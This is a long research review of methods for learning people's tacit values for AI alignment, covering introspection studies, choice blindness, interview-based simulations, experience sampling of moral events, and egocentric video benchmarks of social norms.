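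The psychologists Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. They asked participants about this in every way they could think of, and participants kept saying that the other people had made no difference. Someone like this may care about strangers, but will give a misleading account of when they help.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that people may have compared the pairs from left to right and moved on whenever the next pair was at least as good. If so, the effect of position was a by-product of that rule, and people were right to deny that position had influenced them. A philosopher's commentary on the paper adds that nobody had a good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong.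 The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people can report their reasons when they have them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Critics later reanalysed the job applicant experiment and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning.

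Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about themselves that observers don't, including what they are attending to, what they feel, and what they intend. They claim only that people lack access to the process that turned all this into a choice. So an interviewer can put more trust in the answer to "What did you notice?" than in the answer to "Why did you do it?" The values cards in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial list what a person attends to, so they rely on the more trustworthy kind of answer, although people still have to remember and generalise to give it.

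### A more favourable test

Researchers can now measure how accurately people explain their choices, instead of only showing that people can be wrong about them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then compared the estimates with the weights the person reported.

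The two sets of weights agreed well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 on average. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 with those people excluded. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices. This is the opposite of what Nisbett and Bellows found, and it suggests that people know something about their own choices that outsiders cannot work out.

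People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the measured traits explained the differences, not even how insightful people believed they were. An interviewer therefore cannot identify reliable participants by asking them how well they know themselves.

The experiment also made introspection easier, which limits what it shows about tacit values. The researchers had named all nine features and set them out in a table, and had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Participants didn't have to notice that traffic mattered, or find a word for it. Morris and colleagues think people may be less aware of features that are less explicit, and may prefer not to know what influences them in social situations. The results give good reason to believe people about how much an identified consideration matters to them, but not to assume that they can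 identify every consideration.

### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces in each of 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. They were no better at noticing switches between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

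Participants explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as those they had. Some praised features that only the substituted face had. But not every explanation was invented. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled, so they must have been remembering the face they originally chose.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect when they switched jams and teas after shoppers had picked a favourite. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. *Choice blindness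 in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions.

Some of the same researchers later used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions, on which people might be expected to hold firmer views than on faces or jams. Participants didn't notice most of the reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

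Choice blindness shows that a detailed and confident explanation can be false, so a high specificity score, like those in Guven and colleagues' interviews, does not guarantee that an answer is true. People may still have had reasons for their original choice and simply forgotten the choice because it wasn't important to them. Choice blindness is another reason to be careful with people's approval of a values card, since they may agree with a chatbot's slightly wrong summary and then sincerely give new reasons for it.

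### When explaining a preference changes it

Explaining a preference can also affect the next choice. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote about an unrelated decision. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who gave reasons and 0.55 for the others.

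Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, even if it had little to do with their first reaction. They then adjust their opinion to fit those reasons. An interviewer who presses someone to explain a value they find hard to express could distort it in the same way.

Newell and Shanks dispute this reading in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they gave, perhaps because they expected the researchers to check for consistency. Most of them tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, so they may have mixed up the jams. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though the sample is too small to be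 conclusive. Newell and Shanks also describe an experiment with almost 400 people that found no benefit from distraction before a complex decision, contrary to a popular theory of unconscious thought. That result undermines the idea that people choose better without thinking, but the experiment did not test whether giving reasons changes a preference.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured how people felt about their own choice later, which is a better standard for a preference than agreement with experts, because students can reasonably like a jam that experts rate poorly. Students picked a poster to take home. Those who first analysed their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. For values, this is more worrying than the jam result, because it suggests that giving reasons led some students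 away from what they cared about. But this was a minor choice made within minutes, and a value that someone has reflected on for years may be harder to change.

### Predicting 1,052 people

These experiments concern small, artificial choices. Researchers can test how much a long interview reveals about someone by using it to predict what the person will say or do elsewhere. The largest study of this kind is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which they revised in November 2026 with a current model.

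An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It followed an existing script about their life stories, work, families and views on social issues, and made up its own follow-up questions. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They then played five economic games for real money. In one of these, the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has no say.

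The researchers gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, different information about each participant, leaving out the answers it had to predict, and told it to answer as that person would. Two weeks later, participants answered the same questions and played the same games again. Their *test-retest agreement* measures how consistently they responded, and is a fairer benchmark for the model than perfect prediction.

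| Basis for the prediction | Social survey (correct answers) | Personality (correlation) | Economic games (average error on a 0–1 scale; lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same typical answer for everyone | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
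| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Predicting people's survey answers from their age, sex, race and politics was hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview closed half of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers, and using the interview and survey together closed two thirds. People's accounts of themselves clearly contain a lot of information that their demographics don't.

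But survey answers and personality questionnaires are also self-reports. The result shows that what people say in an interview is consistent with what they say on a form. If someone has a mistaken but stable picture of themselves, it will appear in both the interview and the form, and again two weeks later, and the model will score well for predicting it.

Much of the improvement may also come from plain facts rather than tacit information. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and that the answers to about four in ten could be inferred from them. For example, a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet points reduced it to 68.7%, so the participants' own wording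 contributed little to these predictions.

### Why the interviews did not predict the games

The games come closest to testing whether people do what they say, because players' choices cost them money. Predictions of those choices were no more accurate with interviews and surveys than with demographics alone. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting the average choice for everyone worked about as well.

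One explanation, suggested by Park and colleagues, is that interviews may capture how people see themselves and the values they express, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Somebody who talks about fairness may still keep most of the money when dividing it with a stranger who cannot object.

Another possibility is that the interviews do contain useful evidence, but the model makes little use of it because it is biased towards predicting that people will maximise their earnings. Its simulated players favoured the highest-earning choice more than real participants did. Giving the model interviews and survey answers left this tendency almost unchanged (0.043 on the researchers' measure, against 0.042 with demographics and 0.013 for the participants themselves). With such a bias, even a long account of someone's generosity could have little effect on the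 model's predictions.

The model's predictions followed individual choices less closely when the prompt included survey answers, with or without the interview, than when it included demographics alone. This could mean that people describe themselves in ways that don't match how they play, or that the model drew the wrong conclusions from accurate descriptions.

The researchers also trained a smaller model on other participants' game choices, which might have corrected the tendency to predict too much self-interest. Instead, it overestimated people's generosity. Its error was 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographics, so the interviews still added almost nothing. This doesn't clearly favour the first explanation, because the model predicted nearly the same choice for everyone and so barely used the information about individuals.

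The predictions could not have improved much, because participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on average from one round to the next. Even a perfect understanding of each person could not have reduced the error far below that. The interview script also covered people's lives broadly, not how they share money with strangers, so a failure to predict the games may reflect the limits of this script more than those of interviews in general.

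Researchers could help separate the two explanations by giving the transcripts to human readers and paying them for accurate predictions of the game choices. If the readers predicted better than the model, the interviews must contain information that the model failed to use. If they did no better, the transcripts would be more likely to lack the needed information, though people can be poor judges too. Park and colleagues propose asking participants how they would divide hypothetical sums of money, or adding records of their behavior, such as how they use their computers.

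Several of the researchers have founded or hold shares in companies that simulate people with AI, which if anything makes the disappointing result for the games more credible.

Even a clear mismatch would not prove that someone had misreported their values. A person can value generosity and fail to act on it, as Latané and Darley's bystanders may have done. Inferring people's values from their behaviour can also be mistaken, because people also act out of habit, fear or need.

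### Values inferred from casual chat

Researchers can also infer values from what people say about other things, instead of asking about their values directly. The 20 participants in *AI and My Values* (January 2026) each exchanged an average of about 159 messages with a chatbot over roughly a month. A language model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a standard 57-item questionnaire on the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and self-direction (choosing one's own thoughts and actions).

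The predictions correlated at about 0.58 with participants' own answers. That is a respectable result for conversations that were not about values, but it leaves much unexplained. The model tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. When participants compared the two pictures of their values, 75% preferred the one based on the questionnaire.

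We can't tell from either figure which picture was closer to the truth. The questionnaire drew on participants' own descriptions of themselves, so they would naturally recognise themselves in it. If a month of chat had revealed a value that someone had never noticed, it would have counted as an error in the correlation, and the person might have thought it was wrong too. Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but their general impressions are no better a guide to which picture was more accurate.

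The participants' specific complaints are more useful. They objected when the model gave too much weight to things they happened to mention, or missed cultural nuances. This looks like reporting bias on a small scale. People chatting with a bot may often talk about their plans and frustrations, and seldom mention the family customs they keep without thinking. That could explain why the model underestimated tradition, though biases from its training may also have contributed. Casual chat avoids leading questions about values, but it loses the main advantage of an interview, that someone can ask about what the person has left out.

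### Which missing values can people report?

Self-report works best for values that seem too obvious to mention. A person's culture usually states these values clearly, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to be accurate in such cases. An observer from the same culture might give the same answer, but that matters little to a developer who wants to know what every parent takes for granted about a nursery, since almost any parent could tell them.

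Asking people about their values can also reach those who write little or cannot speak freely. They have no particular difficulty with introspection, so their accounts should be about as reliable as anyone else's, as long as they feel safe enough to be honest. But they are hard to find. In Park and colleagues' sample, which was meant to match the US population, only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%.

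Interviews can only partly capture values that are hard to put into words. They can establish that such a value exists and roughly where it applies, but the jam and poster experiments suggest that pressing people for reasons draws their attention to whatever is easiest to say. Nisbett and Wilson similarly predicted that people would overlook how posture, distance, gaze and tone of voice influence their judgments of one another, partly because there are so few words for these cues. The nurse who knows when a patient wants a hand on the arm relies on them.

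Self-report is weakest for values that go unnoticed until something disturbs them. When asked about an influence they never noticed, people tend to offer a plausible one. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, consider being unable to notice such influences a more common obstacle than any wish to hide unwelcome thoughts, so building trust would not remove it. An interviewer can describe a possible value and see whether the person recognises it, but choice blindness shows that people readily accept as their own a choice they never made. Asking about earlier occasions is only a partial safeguard, because interviews often take place weeks or years after the events discussed, and Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes.

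## What does asking people in the middle of daily life catch that later recall misses?

An interviewer who asks about a decision made last month has to rely on what the person remembers of it. Experience sampling shortens the delay by questioning people several times a day in their normal surroundings. Participants once carried pagers and paper booklets, but now they usually answer a short questionnaire on their phones. Medical researchers call the method *ecological momentary assessment*. It gives people less time to forget an event or tidy up their account of it, but they are still describing themselves, so the limits of introspection remain.

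### When to ask

In *signal-based* sampling, the phone prompts people at random times, so their answers come close to a random sample of their waking hours. In *interval-based* sampling, people answer at set times, such as every evening. This is easier to fit into a day, but people know when the question is coming. In *event-based* sampling, people start the questionnaire themselves whenever a particular event happens. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives the example of smokers who report every cigarette. In *Music listening patterns and their associations with mood regulation, emotional processing* (2026), participants answered one set of questions when they started listening to music and another when they finished.

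Event-based sampling suits rare events, which random prompts mostly miss. But people have to recognise the event and remember to report it, and researchers can't tell how many events go unreported. Sometimes a sensor can detect the event instead. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in four European countries received surveys at random times and also whenever a Fitbit detected 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking or running. No such device can detect an act of loyalty or a snub, so event-based sampling of values depends on people noticing these events themselves.

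### What memory does to an ordinary day

In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, people did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some extra. Looking back, people seem to judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, and to give little weight to its length. Something similar may happen with values. Someone who nursed a parent for a year may vividly remember the night of the fall and the final week, and very little of the daily washing and feeding.

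People also retell events that make good stories, and each retelling strengthens the memory and simplifies its details, while ordinary days become hard to tell apart. This resembles reporting bias, but it happens before anybody writes anything down. When people can't recall particular occasions, they tend to rely on general beliefs about themselves, so a question about how often they help strangers partly measures how helpful they think they are.

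Kahneman and colleagues introduced the *day reconstruction method* in 2004 as a less demanding substitute for repeated prompts. People divide the previous day into episodes and give each one a short title. Then they go through the episodes in order and say when each began and ended, what they were doing, who was there and how they felt. Rebuilding the day in sequence helps them recall its duller parts. The method takes a single session and doesn't interrupt the day, but it still depends on memory, and it misses anything too small to count as an episode. A mother might list "dinner with the children" without mentioning that everyone waited for the youngest to sit down.

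Reports from the moment are not always the better guide to what people value. In one study of students on spring break, their memory of the trip was a better predictor of whether they wanted to repeat it than their ratings during the trip. In the first large day reconstruction study, 909 employed women in Texas reported a better mood while watching television than while looking after their children, but few people would conclude that they valued television more. Experience sampling corrects what people misremember about what happened and how it felt, but adding up someone's moods doesn't show what they care about over a lifetime.

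### Moral events in daily life

*Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) is the best model for sampling moral life. Most earlier research had used questionnaires and invented dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley. Hofmann and colleagues instead prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Participants reported whether, in the past hour, they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act, and described any such act in their own words.

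People sent 13,240 reports, 28.9% of which included a moral or immoral event. Moral acts (15.3% of reports) were slightly more common than immoral ones (13.6%). According to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), the events included helping a lost tourist, giving a homeless person a sandwich, petty theft, and smoking in a car full of children. Many of these small events would probably never come up in an interview about a person's life.

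Hofmann and colleagues sorted the descriptions using *moral foundations theory*, which traces moral judgments to five core concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They also included liberty, a later addition to the theory. Care and harm accounted for 50.6% of all events, followed by fairness at 13.9%. But the theory had no category for honesty (12.8%) or self-discipline (3.8%), so the researchers had to add them. Honesty came up more than twice as often as authority, sanctity or loyalty, which each accounted for around 5%. The five original concerns covered 86.1% of moral acts but only 73.5% of immoral ones.

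Existing text often discusses honesty, so these categories were missing from the theory but not from the written record. The study is more useful to AI for its data on how often each category comes up in an ordinary day. A model can learn from text that people care about honesty and sanctity, but reporting bias makes text a poor guide to how often they come up.

The study also seems to show reporting bias. People were more likely to report doing or receiving something moral than something immoral. But among events they had only heard about, through gossip, social media and other channels, immoral acts were more than twice as common as moral ones. Someone who learned about human conduct only from what people pass on would get a gloomier picture than someone who lived through the same three days. People may also prefer to report their own good deeds, which would exaggerate the difference. This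 is less of a problem for acts done to them, which were also more often moral than immoral.

Repeated prompts also record the order of events within a day, which people could hardly reconstruct months later. Participants who had benefited from a good deed were more likely than average to do one later that day. Those who had done a good deed were more likely to do something immoral afterwards, as if the good deed had excused it.

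### How much do random prompts miss?

Suppose someone spends 20 minutes a day on something that matters to them, such as praying or reading to a child. A prompt sent at a random time in a 12-hour window has a 1 in 36 chance of arriving during the activity. If a study sends 15 prompts, as Hofmann and colleagues' did, the chance of catching the activity at least once is 1 − (35/36)<sup>15</sup>, or about 34%. That falls to about 28% if people answer 79% of the prompts, a typical rate.

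Asking about the past hour makes a big difference. A prompt now catches the activity if it arrives during those 20 minutes or in the 60 minutes after them, which raises the chance to 80 in 720, or 1 in 9. In general, the chance of catching a daily activity at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − a(d + L)/W)<sup>n</sup>

where d is the length of the activity, L is how far back the question reaches, W is the length of the window, n is the number of prompts and a is the share that people answer.

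| What the prompt asks about | Chance per prompt | 15 prompts, all answered | 15 prompts, 79% answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| This moment | 1 in 36 | 34% | 28% |
| The past hour | 1 in 9 | 83% | 75% |

The gain is even larger for brief acts, which are the only places many values show. If someone lowers their voice for 30 seconds a day because a neighbour is asleep, 15 prompts about the present moment have about a 1% chance of catching it. Prompts about the past hour have a 73% chance, if the person remembers something so small and thinks it worth reporting.

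The formula assumes that prompts arrive independently and that people are equally likely to answer whatever they are doing. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who are praying or bathing a child will probably ignore their phones. Asking about the past hour also helps here, because they can report the activity afterwards.

Even with a longer look-back, a study will miss most rare events in a person's life. A three-day study has less than a 1% chance of including a particular person's wedding anniversary. With 1,252 participants, about ten would have an anniversary during their three days, so a large study can still learn something about anniversaries in general. More participants don't help with a festival that everyone celebrates on the same date, because the study either covers that date or doesn't. Something that happens once in 60 years of adult life, such as deciding whether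 to withdraw a parent's life support, has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of falling within someone's three days. Researchers would need about six studies of this size to expect one case. Such choices may reveal more about a person's values than many hours of ordinary life, and an interviewer can ask about them.

Asking people to recall a longer period can also make their reports less accurate. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, compared 315 US adults' reports of their physical activity with readings from a motion sensor on the thigh. They randomly assigned people to report on either the past 120 minutes or the past 5 minutes, and collected reports five times a day for a week. On the first day, the 120-minute group reported 15.2 more active minutes per hour than the sensor recorded. The difference was 11.9 minutes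 on the fourth day and 13.6 on the last. The sensor readings stayed fairly steady, so people's reporting had apparently changed more than their activity.

The five-minute group showed no clear drift, although its reports of activity were further from the sensor's (by about 20 minutes per hour). Part of that gap comes from how activity was defined, because the sensor counted only steps. Toledo and colleagues also note that errors over five minutes and over two hours may not be strictly comparable. Still, their result is a warning for studies of values, where no sensor can show whether a change in answers over the week reflects a change in people's lives.

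### Missed prompts and careless answers

*Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, a post by the makers of the survey app m-Path, reports that meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, typically find average *compliance* of about 79%. Compliance is the share of scheduled prompts that people answer. One of these meta-analyses, *Ecological momentary assessment* (Wrzus and Neubauer, 2022), covers 477 articles.

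Compliance varies widely between participants. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* (2026), it averaged 65% and ranged from 5% to 100%. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, the median participant answered 80% of prompts, but the 1,252 participants together sent only about 70% of the reports they could have (13,240 of 18,780), so some must have answered very few.

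Compliance figures also leave out people who never sign up. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl et al., 2025) combined results from 285 samples of children and teenagers. About 67% of those invited agreed to take part, and participants answered about 72% of prompts. Together, these averages suggest that researchers receive slightly less than half of the answers they seek. Compliance was about 0.8 percentage points lower with each later year of publication.

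More demanding studies tend to get fewer answers, but not by a predictable amount. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies*, which covers 488 studies, found lower compliance in those that ran for more days and sent more prompts in total. The amount of money offered made no clear difference, although m-Path reports that compliance was about 7% higher in studies that paid people than in those that didn't. Toledo and colleagues offered up to 200 dollars for the week, lent everyone a phone, and got 93% compliance.

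For research on values, it matters more which prompts people miss than how many. In the European study with the Fitbits, people answered fewer surveys at weekends, when many of them were probably with family or at worship. Participants in *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* (2026) complained that surveys expired while they were at work, and some found the questions hard to face when they were distressed. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (2026) raises the possibility that conflict with other people makes a missed prompt more likely. Someone arguing with their sister is acting on strong values and is unlikely to stop to answer a survey. Researchers could recover some of these moments by asking people at the next prompt what they were doing when they missed the last one.

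People can also answer without paying attention. Stone, Schneider and colleagues report in their review, *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026), that 706 adults became 32% faster at answering over a week. Practice could explain this, but in another study they cite, the share of answers too fast to be careful rose from 3% to 8% over seven days. Toledo and colleagues cite an analysis of nine clinical studies in which careless answers became more common while compliance stayed at around 80%, so a high response rate doesn't guarantee careful answers. However, in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (2026), people answered fewer than 1% of the questions implausibly fast, despite ten surveys a day.

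Most of these questions ask people to tap a number on a scale. Careless answers probably look different when researchers ask for a description, as Hofmann and colleagues did. Reporting an event took more typing, so the easiest way to save effort was to say nothing had happened, which would make moral events seem rarer than they are.

### Does asking change the answer?

*Reactivity* is a change in people's behaviour or experience caused by the study. Someone who has to report their moral and immoral acts five times a day might start looking for people to help. Hofmann and colleagues gave every participant the same kind of prompts, so they had no unprompted group for comparison.

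Studies on other topics offer some reassurance that monitoring people doesn't change their behaviour much. Toledo and colleagues used sensors and found little change in activity over the week, though people might have become more active from the first day and stayed that way. *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* found no significant change in how long people spent on their phones. A randomised trial, *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life* (2025), asked recently bereaved people about their grief five times a day for two weeks, and found that on average this made their symptoms neither better nor worse. But Toledo and colleagues cite a study in which women at risk of heart disease took about 800 extra steps on the first day. This result is the most worrying one for moral research, because people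 know they ought to walk more, just as they know they ought to be kind.

Changes in how people answer are harder to rule out. Stone and colleagues describe *initial elevation*, where people report stronger feelings at the start of a study than later on for no apparent reason, although not every study finds it. They also describe how people's understanding of a question can shift as they answer it repeatedly. A participant who at first counts only theft and charity as moral events may by the third day also count a colleague's interruption. This shift would distort a count of moral events, but it could also help people notice values they had overlooked. Researchers could therefore take frequencies from the first day or two and look for new kinds of event in the later answers.

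### A prompt records what it asks about

Hofmann and colleagues asked participants about acts they considered moral or immoral. Participants could report a stranger's kindness, but had little reason to mention that passengers on a bus had all left empty seats between each other. People follow this kind of custom without thinking, and it doesn't feel like a moral event until someone breaks it.

The choice of follow-up questions matters just as much. Hofmann and colleagues asked people how happy they felt at that moment and whether their life had a clear sense of purpose. Happiness varied most with whether people had just been treated well or badly, while sense of purpose varied most with whether they had done something good or bad themselves. If the study had asked only about happiness, the results would have suggested that receiving kindness matters more than giving it.

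Researchers have also sampled values directly. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) prompted 374 people seven times a day for a week. People described in their own words what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, then rated how important each of nine values had been to them during that activity. The researchers distinguish *value traits*, what matters to a person in general, from *value states*, what matters at a particular moment. A person who cares deeply about helping others may not be thinking about that while fixing a bicycle. Most questionnaires measure only traits, so researchers can learn little from them about when a value matters to someone.

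Participants in this study could name any activity in answer to the first question, but for the second they could choose only from nine values taken from Schwartz's theory. Someone who had tidied the kitchen so that a flatmate would not feel judged would have had to pick the closest label. Similarly, in Kamath and colleagues' experiment with captions, people mostly supplied the kinds of information they were asked for.

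For values that people take for granted, a more promising prompt might be "What would have bothered you if someone had done it differently just now?" It leads people to imagine a disturbance that would make them notice a value, without naming the value for them. People could still invent an answer, but it would be about a scene in front of them. Values that are hard to put into words would still be hard to capture, because people replying in a hurry on a phone have even less time to find the words than they do in an interview.

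### Diaries and prompts in AI research

In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues used event-based sampling to study how chatbots go wrong for their users. They gave 12 researchers from different disciplines a "misalignment diary" for two weeks. Whenever a chatbot's response didn't fit the situation, participants were to note what they had wanted, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and how the situation ended. In a later workshop, participants discussed why these moments had mattered to them.

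Many entries described plain errors, such as invented references. Others came closer to revealing tacit values. One participant, who was planning research on mental health, wrote that the chatbot had criticised the design for not involving people in crisis. Another asked for publications about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Participants linked these moments to values such as research integrity and care for people. Arzberger and colleagues found that values rarely surfaced explicitly and became visible mainly when something went wrong or felt uncomfortable.

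The diary works well for finding such values, but it cannot show how common they are, because participants recorded only the problems they noticed and chose to report. Participants also often struggled to connect an incident with a value, even with three hours of workshop time. The researchers recruited all 12 participants through their academic networks, and nobody used the diaries to change a model.

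AI can also decide when to prompt people and what to ask. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, September 2026) describes a system that picks six of 18 possible questions and a delay of 30 minutes to 12 hours before the next prompt. Two simple statistical models propose the questions and the delay, and a small language model makes the final choice and explains it.

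The researchers tested the system only on old data, from 79 Dutch students who had answered four prompts a day during the first Covid lockdown. They used their own formula to score each choice of questions by how informative the student's next answers were. The full system scored 0.83 out of 1, and the statistical models alone scored 0.85, so the language model did not improve the choice of questions. No one has yet answered prompts chosen by the system, so it's unknown whether they would be less of a burden or lead to fewer missed answers.

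This approach might also make tacit values harder to study. The scoring formula favours questions whose answers are likely to change, which makes sense for tracking depression or loneliness. But a value that someone takes for granted will tend to produce the same answer every time, so the system would learn to stop asking about it. And if the system prompts people more often at moments it predicts will be interesting, researchers would have to correct for how likely each moment was to trigger a prompt before estimating from the answers how often something happens.

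Ahmadi and colleagues used experience-sampling data to train a language model to choose prompts, not to act on anyone's values. There seems to be no published example of using such data to align a model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an October overview, describes training on demonstrations and on people's preferences between answers. The nearest case may be *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), which trained models on 594 descriptions of how a person might endorse or act on Schwartz's values in everyday situations. The researchers wrote these descriptions from the theory rather than collecting them from people's daily lives.

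Testing a model would be an easier first step than training one. Hofmann and colleagues have made their data public, so researchers could compare a model's estimates of how often different kinds of moral event occur in an ordinary day with what people reported. But the paper is probably in current models' training data, so a fair test would need a new round of experience sampling.

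## What can video, movement and bodily signals show?

A camera can record how far apart two people stand, or who steps aside in a doorway, even if neither of them noticed. Recordings ought to help most with values that people have not noticed or find hard to put into words. Interviews and phone prompts reach these values least well because they rely on people to describe what happened.

Researchers use recordings of ordinary activity, physical interaction with a machine (such as pushing a robot arm to correct it), and involuntary signals such as gaze, facial expression, heart rate and brain activity. To teach a model about values, developers have to turn this data into a training signal, and their method differs for each type.

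Developers can train a model on recordings of ordinary activity to predict what happens next. The model then learns what people usually do, including things they wish they didn't do. Developers can also ask viewers what the person in the clip *should* do, and train the model on the answers. A push on a robot arm is better evidence of what someone wants, because people rarely bother to push a robot that is doing well. A program can therefore treat the corrected movement as better than the planned one. A frown has no such fixed meaning, so researchers first have to record people in a situation where they already know what those people want, and work out how their faces change when things go well or badly.

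### First-person video and physical social norms

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses *egocentric video*, filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, to test how well AI models understand *physical social norms*, the norms for how to act around others in a physical setting. It divides these norms into seven categories: safety, privacy, politeness, cooperation, personal space, coordination (anticipating what others will do and adapting to it) and communication (making one's intentions clear). The clips come from Ego4D, a collection of about 3,650 hours of video of everyday activity.

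Each clip ends just before a social interaction. The model chooses what the wearer should do next from four actions and "none of the above", and picks the best justification. It also marks every sensible action, even if it isn't the best. In one clip, a hiking companion has a boot stuck in the mud. The wearer could step in to help, stay back and offer encouragement, or find another route. The right answer is to move to dry ground and act as an anchor while the companion pulls free, which balances helpfulness against safety.

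Language models wrote most of the options. One model described the clip, and GPT-4o then altered the description to create three other situations and proposed the best action for each. In the researchers' example, someone is walking a dog beside a road and should keep it on a lead. In the other situations, it would be better to lure a stray dog with a treat, carry a small dog through a muddy field, or let a guide dog lead the way. Each wrong answer would be right in one of the other situations, so a model has to understand the scene to rule it out.

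The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the scene, then paid 90 people in the United States to check the rest. These viewers answered before seeing what the wearer did next, and could write their own action if none of the options fitted. Two of them had to agree on the best action. The right answer is therefore what they thought the wearer should do, whether or not the wearer did it. After settling disagreements and making a final selection, the researchers kept 1,853 questions from 1,077 videos, out of an initial 4,446.

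People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model scored 53.7% in Rezaei and colleagues' June 2025 version (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 53.9% in the published version (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Always picking the same option would have scored 25.3%. The researchers also read the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor judgment about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. Models did best on safety and coordination, and worst on communication and politeness, where the right action often depends on a glance or a gesture.

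Small score differences between models mean little here, because scores changed substantially between the June and published versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 36.0% to 25.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 47.2% to 53.9%.

### Does a written description leave something out?

Rezaei and colleagues also gave some models a written description of the scene instead of the video, and gave others only the questions. This comes close to a direct test of whether text leaves out something that matters for norms.

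| Model | No scene | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 15.3% | 32.7% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1% | 36.5% | – |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
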